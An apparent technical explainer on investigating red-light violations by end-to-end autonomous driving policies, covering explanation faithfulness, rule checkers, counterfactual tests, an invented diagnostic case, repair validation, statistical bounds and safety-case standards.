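Suppose a car ran a red light, but the model's logged explanation was "stop for the red light". The investigator should first check the plan from the same moment. If the plan was to stop at the line, it agrees with the explanation, and the fault is in the controller or the brakes.

If the model writes that the light is red but plans to drive on, the text is evidence, though not proof, that the network had information about the red light. The model could also have written this because it detected cars waiting at a junction. To check, the investigator can change the light to green in the saved images, with the usual controls for image edits, and have the model write a new reason. If it still writes "red", its answer didn't depend on the light's colour. If it writes "green", the network did distinguish the colours, which rules out a complete failure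 to detect the light.

Other causes are still possible, such as the light having too little influence on the plan or the network detecting it too late. To test whether the text itself has any influence, the investigator can take a similar scene where the policy stops, keep the image unchanged, and insert text that gives a reason to keep driving.

The sentence and the path come from two networks whose outputs can conflict without anything in the system having compared them. The mismatch therefore does not show that the car "knew" the light was red and chose to ignore it.

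Other recorded reasons support weaker conclusions.

| Recorded reason | Tempting conclusion | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The light is green" | The plan relied on a misread light | The text may be wrong while the plan depended on speed or another car |
| "Follow the car ahead" | The network missed the light | Labellers taught the model to name the nearest cause |
| "Keep lane, the road is clear" | The network detected nothing relevant | The model may write this whenever its plan is to drive on |

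A model's explanation can get the scene wrong. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model specifically to state facts about driving scenes, and it still missed about a third of the red lights in real images. They recommend checking separately whether a stated fact is right, whether it changes the driving and whether the change helps. They detected no benefit from giving the facts to two trained planning components, so they also tried using explicit rules to filter plans against the facts.

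An investigator needs the explanation that the car saved when it broke the rule, along with the plan, the input and the random seed. A rerun with another seed may produce a different reason for the same frame. If the car didn't save the explanation, a new one from the same model only shows what the model can write about the scene, which it may never have written on the road.

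## Adding readable outputs and explicit rule checks

A model's written reason for its plan is of little use to an investigator if the plan doesn't depend on it. Developers can address this at design time by choosing which readable quantities the system records and how much those quantities can change the plan. There are four main designs, and one car can combine several.

| Design | What it records | Does the plan depend on it? | How it fails |
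|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary head | Detected lights, lanes and objects | Not necessarily | The head is right, but the plan doesn't follow it |
| Readable bottleneck | The only facts the planner receives | Yes | Facts missing from the list can't affect the plan |
| Separate rule scores | A score per rule for each candidate plan | Yes, through the total | Other scores outweigh the rule, or the rule's score is wrong |
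| Independent checker | The rule that each rejected plan broke | Only when it rejects a plan | It misses the light, or rejects every plan |

### Auxiliary heads

Developers add auxiliary heads partly because they help a network learn from fewer examples. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), who work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, give the example of a farm vehicle, which a camera records at the roadside far more often than directly ahead. A network that learns only from the driver's steering and braking learns little from the roadside cases, while one that also has to detect every vehicle learns from all of them. The same should apply to an unusual traffic light that governs another lane.

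Tesla's network can also produce readable outputs. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) says engineers can prompt the network to predict traffic lights, signs, road boundaries and objects, and use the results for debugging. But he says only the control actions matter in the car and "everything else is auxiliary". After a car runs a red light, Tesla could run the network on the saved images and use these outputs to check whether it had detected the light was red. Tesla would still need an experiment to find out whether that information affected the plan.

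### Making the plan pass through readable quantities

With a readable bottleneck, the planner receives a list such as "light for this lane: red, stop line: 30 metres, car ahead: none" instead of images. An engineer can change "red" to "green" in a saved list and rerun the planner without having to edit an image convincingly.

The planner can't respond to anything the list of readable outputs leaves out, such as a police officer's raised hand. The outputs can also stop matching their labels. If developers train the whole network only to reduce its planning error, the number labelled "probability of red" may start to rise whenever cars are queuing. To prevent this, developers have to keep training that output against the true colour of the light.

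Many systems produce readable quantities but also let other information bypass them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange unlabelled internal features as well as objects and road layout. These features keep details that a list of objects would lose, but because the plan can depend on them, the readable part may not explain it.

Huang and colleagues, whose training method replaces parts of the human driver's path with lane centre lines, tie perception more closely to the plan. Their network scores the left, current and right lanes, then plans using the highest-scoring lane's features. If the car drifted out of its lane, these scores would help an engineer tell whether the network had chosen the wrong lane or followed the right one badly.

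They added the parts of their method one at a time and measured success in merging and overtaking scenarios in Bench2Drive.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.9% |
| Centre lines added as targets | 25.4% |
| Lane selection added | 34.1% |
| Penalty for overlapping with other vehicles added | 54.2% |

This is good evidence that linking the plan to detected lanes and vehicles helps in these scenarios. The network also learns to detect traffic lights, but none of the three additions connects a red light to a stop. It succeeded on 43.7% of Bench2Drive's traffic-sign routes, much better than VAD, the planner it builds on (19.2%), but worse than DriveTransformer (52.1%) and DriveAdapter (56.4%). A route also counts as a failure if the car crashes, so these figures don't measure red-light compliance alone.

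The method also depends on accurate perception during training. If the network detects a centre line in the wrong place, that line becomes the target for the plan.

### A score for each rule

A planner that chooses between candidate plans can give each one a single overall score or a separate score for each rule. Motzkus and Bernhard compare iPad, which mainly predicts the overall score, with GTRS, which has a separate output for each component.

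Suppose a planner multiplies its traffic-light score by a score for everything else. At a red light, the plan to drive on gets $0.70 \times 0.95 = 0.665$ and the plan to stop gets $0.99 \times 0.65 = 0.644$, so the car drives on. With only the two final scores, an engineer would know that the choice was close. With the separate scores, the engineer can also see that 0.70 is far too high for a plan that crosses the line on red. If that score had been 0.10, the plan to drive on would have scored 0.095 and the car would have stopped.

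High scores are harder to interpret because GTRS also gives them to scenes without a light. A high score can mean that the light is green, that the plan stops in time, or that the network failed to detect the light. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest training such outputs to detect violations instead, then converting the result into a compliance score. A high violation score would indicate that the network had detected evidence of a violation, but a low one could still mean that it had failed to detect the light.

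A separate score can also rely on the wrong cue, like the GTRS traffic-light score that a feature for the car ahead influences.

### One plan through a red-light checker

An independent checker tests plans after the planner proposes them. The following example uses Jain and colleagues' stop-line test from *Seeing Is Not Steering*, which requires every part of the car to stay behind the line while the light is red.

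A car is travelling at 12 m/s, with its front bumper 30 metres from the stop line. The planner's top-ranked plan is to continue at the same speed.

1. The checker looks up the light for the car's lane and gets "red, 30 metres".
2. It simulates how the controller would carry out the plan. In four seconds, the car would travel $12 \times 4 = 48$ metres.
3. It subtracts this from the distance to the line: $30 - 48 = -18$ metres.
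4. The result is negative, so the checker rejects the plan and records the reason.

It then tests the planner's other candidates.

| Candidate plan | Planner's score | Distance in 4 s | Space before the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 12 m/s | 0.82 | 48.0 m | −18.0 m | Rejected |
| Brake at 2.0 m/s² | 0.74 | 32.0 m | −2.0 m | Rejected |
| Brake at 2.3 m/s² | 0.68 | 29.6 m | +0.4 m | Passes |
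| Brake at 3.0 m/s² | 0.61 | 24.0 m | +6.0 m | Passes |

The car follows the third plan because it has the highest score of those that pass. But after four seconds, the car is still moving at 2.8 m/s and has only 0.4 metres left, so it would have to brake at 9.8 m/s², harder than most cars can. A better checker would also require enough room to stop from the plan's final speed. Braking at 4 m/s², the car would need about one metre, so the third plan would fail and the car would follow the fourth.

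### When the checker misreads the light

If the checker misses the red light, all four plans pass and the car drives through it. Jain and colleagues point out that a missed fact produces no change, so the log contains no rejection. To find the error, an engineer has to compare the checker's recorded facts with the camera images, which is only possible if the car saves those facts even when every plan passes.

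A wrong distance can have the same effect. If the checker places the stop line 36 metres away instead of 30, the plan that brakes at 2.0 m/s² passes the check with four metres to spare, but the car stops two metres past the real line. If the checker reads a green light as red, the car brakes for no reason and the car behind may hit it.

The vision-language model that supplies the facts for *Seeing Is Not Steering* often makes these errors. It missed about a third of the red lights in real images and was wrong about 23% of the lights it reported as red.

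A checker helps most when it fails in different scenes from the planner. Suppose the planner would run 2% of red lights and the checker misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the car runs 0.1% of red lights. If both use the same detector, they may miss the same lights, and the rate could stay at 2%.

### When every plan fails

Now suppose the checker first detects the red light when the car is 12 metres from the line, still travelling at 12 m/s. The candidate plan with the hardest braking slows the car at 4 m/s², which would stop it after 18 metres, six metres past the line. The checker rejects every plan, so the system needs another way to choose what the car does.

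When no plan passes the check, Jain and colleagues return to the planner's original choice. This makes sense in an experiment because the checker then doesn't affect which plan is chosen. On the road, it would mean driving through the light at full speed. Choosing the plan with the smallest overrun would leave the car six metres past the line, perhaps in the path of cross traffic. A separate emergency stop at 7 m/s² would take 10.3 metres and keep the car behind the line, as long as the road is dry and nobody is close behind. Whichever fallback developers choose, the log should record that no plan passed, so that an engineer can distinguish this case from one in which the original plan passed.

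### When stopping would cause a collision

Suppose the junction ahead is empty and the car is 20 metres from the line when it detects the red light. A lorry is following 10 metres behind at the same speed. The car can stop at the line by braking at 3.6 m/s². The lorry's driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², so the lorry needs 36 metres to stop but has only 30, and it would hit the car.

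Suppose a car is approaching a red light at an empty junction, and stopping would cause a collision. A checker that gives every rule equal force rejects both stopping and driving on, so it needs a ranking of the rules to choose between them. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the car may cross the junction, and the log should record which rule the checker overrode and why.

Such an exception can cause violations, because a wrong prediction about the lorry could let the car run the light. Jain and colleagues' checker gets its facts from front cameras, so it wouldn't detect the lorry. It also assumes that other road users keep their current velocity. If developers added a rear camera without changing that assumption, the checker would predict a collision with nearly every vehicle following closely, including those whose drivers were about to brake.

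In this example, the conflict exists only because the car reacted late. If it had started braking 30 metres from the line, 2.4 m/s² would have been enough, and the lorry would have had 40 metres. An investigator should therefore also find out why the car didn't brake earlier.

### Gains and losses in *Seeing Is Not Steering*

Jain and colleagues tested how stated facts affect Drive-JEPA, a planner they left unchanged. Their checker applies five rules: stay within the free width of the road, keep clear of other road users, stay out of oncoming lanes, stop before the line at a red light, and go no more than three metres beyond the free distance, which is how far the car can travel before it first has to stop.

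A checker might improve the score just by replacing bad plans, even if its facts are wrong. To test this, the researchers built a control that switched to the planner's next-best plan in the same frames without using any facts. They also built a stronger system with a new path scorer and a memory of the previous plan, and added only the free-distance limit to it. The table gives changes in the NAVSIM score, which runs from 0 to 100.

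| Comparison | Test scenes | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules, compared with no checker | Hard test | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) |
| Five rules, compared with the control | Hard test | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Five rules with exact facts, compared with its control | Hard test | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |
| Free-distance limit added | Hard test | +0.3, within noise |
| Free-distance limit added | Ordinary test | −2.0 |
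| Free-distance limit added | 344 ordinary scenes where the original planner failed | +3.7 (1.0 to 6.4) |
| Free-distance limit added | All other ordinary scenes | −2.1 (−2.3 to −1.9) |

The checker improved the score, but the model's facts may not be the reason. The stated fact matched the simulator in only 40% of the 1,221 frames that the checker changed. A later round of training made the facts about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate, yet the checker's gain fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. With exact facts from maps and labels, the checker clearly outperformed the control, so correct facts probably help.

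The free-distance limit helped mainly where the planner was already failing. Even there, distances from other scenes worked about as well as the correct ones, so the benefit may have come simply from stopping sooner. In the other scenes, the limit shortened plans that were already safe. Developers can't easily switch it on only where it helps, because the researchers identified the failures afterwards, using the simulator.

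This doesn't show that the limit prevents red-light violations. Traffic-light compliance on the ordinary test was 99.9% with and without the limit. Its three-metre tolerance could also let a plan end past the stop line, since the stronger system doesn't apply the separate red-light rule.

The main benefit for diagnosis is that each intervention has a recorded reason, which an engineer can compare with the scene. The researchers also tried giving the facts to a trained component that re-ranked the plans instead. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the hard-test frames, but nobody could tell which fact was responsible.

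### Why developers disagree

Elluswamy argues that driving trade-offs are hard to write as code and that the interface between perception and planning loses information, including how uncertain the perception is.

Wayve objects to written safety rules. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says such logic "becomes brittle" in situations that nobody predicted (Shirouzu, Reuters, July 2026). He argues that human drivers stay safe in these situations by becoming more cautious.

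Waymo considers separate checks essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Waymo's experience running a large driverless service gives this claim some weight, but neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying post compares the same system with and without the checks. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a head start.

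Mobileye's leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, argue in *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (2023) that society should have a say in how cars trade safety against usefulness, and that developers must be able to fix a repeatable mistake without making the rest of the driving worse. Their earlier paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), proves that in some cases end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training meaningful components separately. It does not prove that reading a traffic light is one of those cases.

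Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make a more recent argument about rare situations in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. They analyse a small network whose common training examples have more than one right answer. The random variation in those answers drowns out the signal from rare examples, so a situation that is ten times rarer needs about a hundred times as much training. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out end-to-end learning. They also recommend auxiliary outputs, and their *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) explains that an end-to-end network can have these.

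Both sides give some ground in practice.

| Developer | Learned end to end | Readable or rule-based part |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network from cameras to control | Auxiliary outputs for lights, signs and objects |
| Wayve | One system from sensors to driving decisions | A "safety map" that identifies safe paths |
| Waymo | Components trained together through internal features | Objects, road layout and a separate check of every path |
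| Mobileye | End-to-end learning for some functions | Separate sensing and planning, and written safety rules |

The written rules in the last row are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes as principles that a system doesn't need to learn. The paper also acknowledges that a readable description of the scene can leave out something important, and suggests adding a subsystem that bypasses the description.

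Even a pure end-to-end system depends on rules that people wrote, because developers use such rules to select its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite Elon Musk's example of removing human rolling stops from Tesla's recordings. They suspect that mistakes in such filters are harder to find than mistakes in driving code. If a car rolls through a stop sign, its developer should check the filter as well as the network.

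Tesla's point about lost information is a good argument against a readable bottleneck but a much weaker one against an independent checker, because the planner still receives the full images. Wayve's point about unforeseen situations applies to a checker with written rules, but it applies less to red lights, where the rule is simple and the difficulty is mostly in detecting the right light.

A checker can also be opaque. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's validation layer as a separate AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. If that layer approves a plan to run a red light, Waymo's engineers may have a second network to diagnose, unless the layer records the light, the stop line and the rule it applied.

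## Working a case from violation to confirmed cause

The following case and its measurements are invented. An end-to-end car approaches a junction where its route goes straight on. The light for its lane is red, and the car stops a metre before the line with no car ahead. Another car is waiting beside it in the left-turn lane. After nine seconds, the left-turn lane gets a green arrow and that car drives off. Less than a second later, the end-to-end car also sets off and crosses the line, although its light stays red for another 12 seconds.

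The video shows no police officer, emergency vehicle or other exception, so the car broke the rule. There are five possible causes:

- The network did not register the red light when the car set off.
- The network registered the light, but the light had little influence on the plan. The car had stopped for some other reason.
- The policy used the green arrow for the left-turn lane.
- Another cue, such as the neighbouring car driving off, outweighed the red light.
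- The plan was to wait, but the controller didn't follow it.

The table shows the results to expect from each cause. "Waits" and "drives on" describe the plan, not the car's actual movement. The costs are rough estimates for a team that already has the necessary tools.

| Test | Light not registered | Registered, not used | Other lane's light | Other cue | Controller | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
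| Compare the saved plan with the car's movement | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Waits | Logs; an hour |
| Turn the car's own light green just before it sets off | Waits | Waits | Either | Drives on | Drives on | A working copy of the policy; a day |
| Probe the network for red as the car sets off | No red | Red | Red | Red | Red | The network's parameters; several days |
| Turn the arrow red but let the neighbouring car leave | Unclear | Unclear | Waits | Drives on | Waits | A working copy of the policy; several days |
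| Keep the arrow green but make the neighbouring car stay | Unclear | Unclear | Drives on | Waits | Waits | A working copy of the policy; several days |

If the policy used the wrong light, the second test has two possible results. A policy that follows only the arrow would not react to a change in its own light, but one that treats any green light as permission to go would.

Before editing the arrow or the neighbouring car, engineers should find out whether the car's own red light affected the plan. If the network missed or ignored that light, almost anything could have set the car moving, and the results of those edits would be hard to interpret.

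### What each investigator can do

An outside investigator may have video, witnesses and the junction's signal records. These can establish the violation but can't rule out any of the five causes. The investigator could rebuild the situation on a closed track with a car of the same model and software version, since an update could have changed the network. Suppose the car drives on in 6 of 20 trials when the neighbouring car leaves, and in none of 20 when it stays, with the arrow green every time. If the neighbouring car made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that all six violations fell in the first group.

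A regulator with logs can compare the plan with the car's movement. If the car also logged that it detected a red light, that is evidence that it didn't miss the light. But the regulator can't test the policy on edited images without the developer's help or a working copy of the policy.

Logs can leave several possible causes open even in a modular car. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Uber crash that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software detected her 5.2 seconds before impact but classified her as a stationary vehicle. The logs ruled out a failure to detect her and a control error. They didn't show whether the wrong prediction of her path came from the prediction software or from the misclassification, or whether the planner could have handled a pedestrian crossing the road there at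 all.

How much a regulator can check also depends on when the recording starts. A May 2026 proposal for the new UN rules on automated driving specifies images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. In the invented case, a recording that began seven seconds before the car set off would show the arrow and the neighbouring car, but not the approach to the light.

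The developer can run all five tests but has an interest in the result. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for the saved inputs, the exact network version and any random seeds, so that someone else can repeat the tests.

### Ruling out three causes

Suppose the developer's engineers start with the saved plan. As the car set off, the plan was to travel 15 metres in four seconds, and the car followed it closely, which rules out the controller as the cause.

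They then take the last frame in which the network still planned to wait and change the traffic light that applies to the car to green. The planned distance rises from 0 to 16 metres. Twenty control edits, such as recolouring shop signs, change it by at most 0.4 metres. The network had therefore detected the light, and the light affected the plan.

The network could still have stopped representing the light a moment later, so the engineers also use a probe tested on pairs of images that differ only in the light. The probe gives red a probability of 0.97 in the last waiting frame and 0.96 in the first frame with a plan to drive on, so nothing suggests that the network stopped representing the light.

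Two possible causes remain, the green arrow and the neighbouring car. The arrow changed and the car moved within a second of each other, so the log fits both explanations. Another probe wouldn't help much, because the network could represent the arrow without using it. The engineers need a test whose result would differ between the two explanations.

### Separating the arrow from the moving car

The engineers edit the images to show every combination of arrow colour and neighbouring car, keeping the car's own light red. This policy uses the last two seconds of images, so they edit all of those frames.

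| Arrow | Neighbouring car | Planned distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Leaves | 15.0 m |
| Red | Leaves | 14.2 m |
| Green | Stays | 0.6 m |
| Red | Stays | 0.0 m |

The policy set off because the neighbouring car did. On average, that car's departure adds 14.3 metres to the plan, and the green arrow adds 0.7 metres.

All four scenes could happen on a real road, since a driver may react slowly to a green arrow or turn left on red.

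This result comes from only one junction, so the engineers should repeat the test at other junctions where the car waits beside another vehicle. They could also test whether the policy responds to the other vehicle's movement or to its brake lights going out, which would help them choose scenes for retraining the policy.

### Root-cause tools mostly need module logs

Researchers have automated parts of this search, mainly for modular pipelines. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 relevant papers after a literature search that returned 6,641 results. The study excluded end-to-end systems, so its count doesn't show how many tools exist for them, but it notes that many existing techniques assume access to internal modules.

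Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) present *ROCAS*, a tool that replays an accident in a simulator and changes the surroundings until the accident disappears. It then compares the messages between modules in the two runs to find the module where they first differ, and searches that module's settings for one that prevents the accident. They tested it on 144 simulated accidents. In one type of accident, a car stopped in a roundabout because it had partly mistaken a red truck for a red light. The software estimated a probability of about 0.2 that the car should brake, and it braked at anything above 0.1.

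In another type, the car braked for a traffic light that didn't apply to it. The tool prevented this by raising the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. This shows which setting was involved, but keeping the change could be dangerous because the car might fail to brake for real red lights. Feng and colleagues say that the tool can help tune settings but not fix them. They checked for new hazards on 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives and found higher mission success. But a car can run a red light and still complete its mission, so this measure could miss the problem.

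On an end-to-end policy, their tool can identify only the object that triggered the accident. That would still be useful in the invented case, where the neighbouring car was the trigger.

Other tools depend even more on separate modules. Wan and colleagues replace one module's output with an ideal version from the simulator and check whether the violation disappears. Their tool identified the right module for every real bug in their tests, but an end-to-end policy has no module outputs to replace. *ACAV* (2024) found causal events in 103 of 110 accident recordings from Apollo. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, report that ACAV doesn't handle traffic-rule violations well. Their own tool covers these violations and found the faulty module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs, but it needs module recordings, design documents and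 source code.

Some tools work without rerunning the scene. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), for example, uses only the incident recording, but it is designed for vehicle software with several communicating components.

*CorrectAD* (2025) comes closest to working without module logs. A language model receives video from six cameras and the end-to-end policy's plan, and judges whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a collision. These categories describe the scene, not what happened inside the network. In the invented case, the tool might well name the neighbouring car, but that would only be a second model's hypothesis, and the engineers would still have to test it by changing that car.

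### Confirming the cause with a repair

If the diagnosis is right, training the policy not to follow neighbouring cars should prevent the same violation at new junctions. To test this, the engineers could retrain one copy of the policy on 2,000 simulated waits in which a neighbouring car leaves and the expert stays at the red light. As a control, they could train another copy for the same length of time on 2,000 waits in which both cars stay until their lights turn green.

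They then test all versions at 200 junctions that were not in the training data.

| Failures in 200 waits | Original | Targeted repair | Control repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on red after the neighbouring car leaves | 46 | 4 | 41 |
| Drives on red while the neighbouring car stays | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fails to set off within 3 s of its own green light | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Three results together would confirm the diagnosis: the targeted repair prevents most of the violations, the same amount of other training at red lights prevents few, and the car still sets off when its own light turns green. The third result rules out the possibility that the repair only made the car less likely to move.

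The engineers should also check whether the policy now ignores neighbouring cars when it shouldn't. If a car alongside suddenly brakes, for instance, there may be a pedestrian hidden from view.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports experiments that show why the control matters. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues generated 50 dangerous scenes for each of two planners, targeting that planner's weaknesses, and retrained only the planning part of each network. The three control repairs used the same number of scenes and the same training method, but different kinds of scene.

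| Closed-loop collision rate | DiffusionDrive | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| Recovery from small path errors | 34.7% | 23.8% |
| Scripted dangerous vehicles | 34.3% | 17.9% |
| Dangerous vehicles not aimed at the planner | 38.8% | 19.1% |
| Scenes aimed at the planner's weaknesses | 19.2% | 12.2% |

SparseDrive's improvement of 15.8 percentage points can't all be credited to the targeting, because the control with scripted scenes alone improved by 10.1 points. The case for targeting is much stronger for DiffusionDrive, which barely improved with the other scenes. Collision rates in normal driving stayed about the same for both planners after the targeted repair.

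Seyam and colleagues retrained only the planning part because DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. In their data, it also detected the other vehicle in about 92% of the runs without a collision, so missed detections don't explain why it crashed in some runs and not others. Retraining the planning part can't show that planning rather than perception was at fault, because every repair they compared left perception unchanged.

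A control that is too weak can also mislead. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues also tried their recovery training with deliberate errors in the route. The policy's pass rate on Odyssey turns rose by 8 and 9 percentage points with two such repairs. They then trained a control for just as many steps without new data. Its pass rate was 9 points higher than that of a control trained for half as long. None of the repairs they could compare with the longer-trained control was clearly better, so most of the gain had come from longer training.

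Engineers should count new failures separately from repairs. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) reports a method that repaired 117 of 244 unsafe scenarios but made 13 of 1,464 safe ones unsafe, reducing the number of unsafe scenarios from 244 to 140. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports 93 repairs and 20 regressions on a set of difficult scenes. An overall score would hide these regressions. It can also hide a successful repair, as with the red-light reward in *DriveZero*.

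### What 300 approaches without a violation show

Suppose the repaired car makes 300 independent approaches to red lights and never runs one. If its true violation rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The car could therefore still run up to about 1% of red lights. At ten red lights a day, that would be one violation every ten days on average. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of approaches.

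| Independent approaches without a violation | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single violation in the 300 approaches would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the approaches are independent and typical of the roads where the car will drive. Repeated approaches to one junction meet neither condition, because the signal positions, lane layout and background stay the same, and a policy that handles the junction once will probably handle it again. In a simulator without randomness, an exact repeat adds no information.

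Suppose the 300 approaches consist of ten at each of 30 junctions, and the policy either always succeeds or always fails at a given junction. The engineers then have only 30 independent results, and the policy could fail at up to 9.5% of junctions. If all 300 approaches were at one junction, the limit would be 95%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. With $m$ approaches per junction and a correlation of $\rho$ between results at the same junction, $n$ approaches are worth roughly

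$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten approaches at each of 30 junctions and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 55, which raises the limit from 1.0% to 5.3%. The engineers can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so they need earlier results or a cautious assumption.

The effect is large in real data. *LaWanle* uses 99 HUGSIM turns with eight starts each, for 792 runs, but the turns come from only 22 places. The model garage passed 51.3% of the runs. If the runs were all independent, the 95% interval would be about 48% to 55%. Gao and colleagues allowed for shared scenes and got an interval of 34% to 67%, about as wide as 35 independent runs would give.

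### Using the diagnosis in a safety argument

New international rules call for a safety case from manufacturers and don't set a single performance threshold. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

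According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, one part is a technical regulation that requires a safety management system, monitoring of cars in service, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The other part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. Both parts concern systems that do all of the driving, so they don't cover supervised systems such as Tesla's FSD.

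Several voluntary standards help developers build a safety case, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains how most of them divide the work. The invented diagnosis would contribute something different to each standard.

| Standard | What it covers | Contribution of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions | Evidence that the controller worked correctly |
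| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough | A condition that triggers the failure: a neighbouring car leaves first |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | A new requirement: another lane's traffic must not start the car on red |
| ISO 34502 | Safety evaluation using scenarios | A scenario to test at many junctions |
| UL 4600 | The overall safety case | Evidence about the claim that the car obeys red lights |

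The requirement for the AI component follows a recommendation in ISO/PAS 8800 to derive safety requirements partly from weaknesses discovered in operation (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). But the standard doesn't specify how rare red-light violations must be. It assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025).

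A diagnosis can also resolve a specific objection. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers record "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a claim) in the safety case. The violation is a defeater for the claim that the car waits at red lights. The repair and its tests resolve the doubt about neighbouring cars, but not doubts about sun glare, unusual signals or roadworks.

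The overall violation rate depends on all such conditions:

$$r = \sum_k f_k q_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the share of red-light approaches in which condition $k$ occurs, and $q_k$ is the probability that the car runs the light in that condition. Suppose a neighbouring car leaves first in 5% of approaches. The original policy ran the light in 46 of 200 tests of this condition, or 23%, so the condition added about 1.15 percentage points to the overall rate. After the repair, the policy failed in 4 of 200 tests, or 2%, so the condition adds about 0.1 points. The diagnosis gives no figure for the other conditions, and retraining may have changed their failure rates too.

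The developer needs a large sample of ordinary driving to measure the overall rate. Serious crashes are much rarer than red lights, so direct evidence about them takes far longer to collect. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that an automated car must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If the developer retrains the network during that time, the earlier miles are evidence about a different policy.
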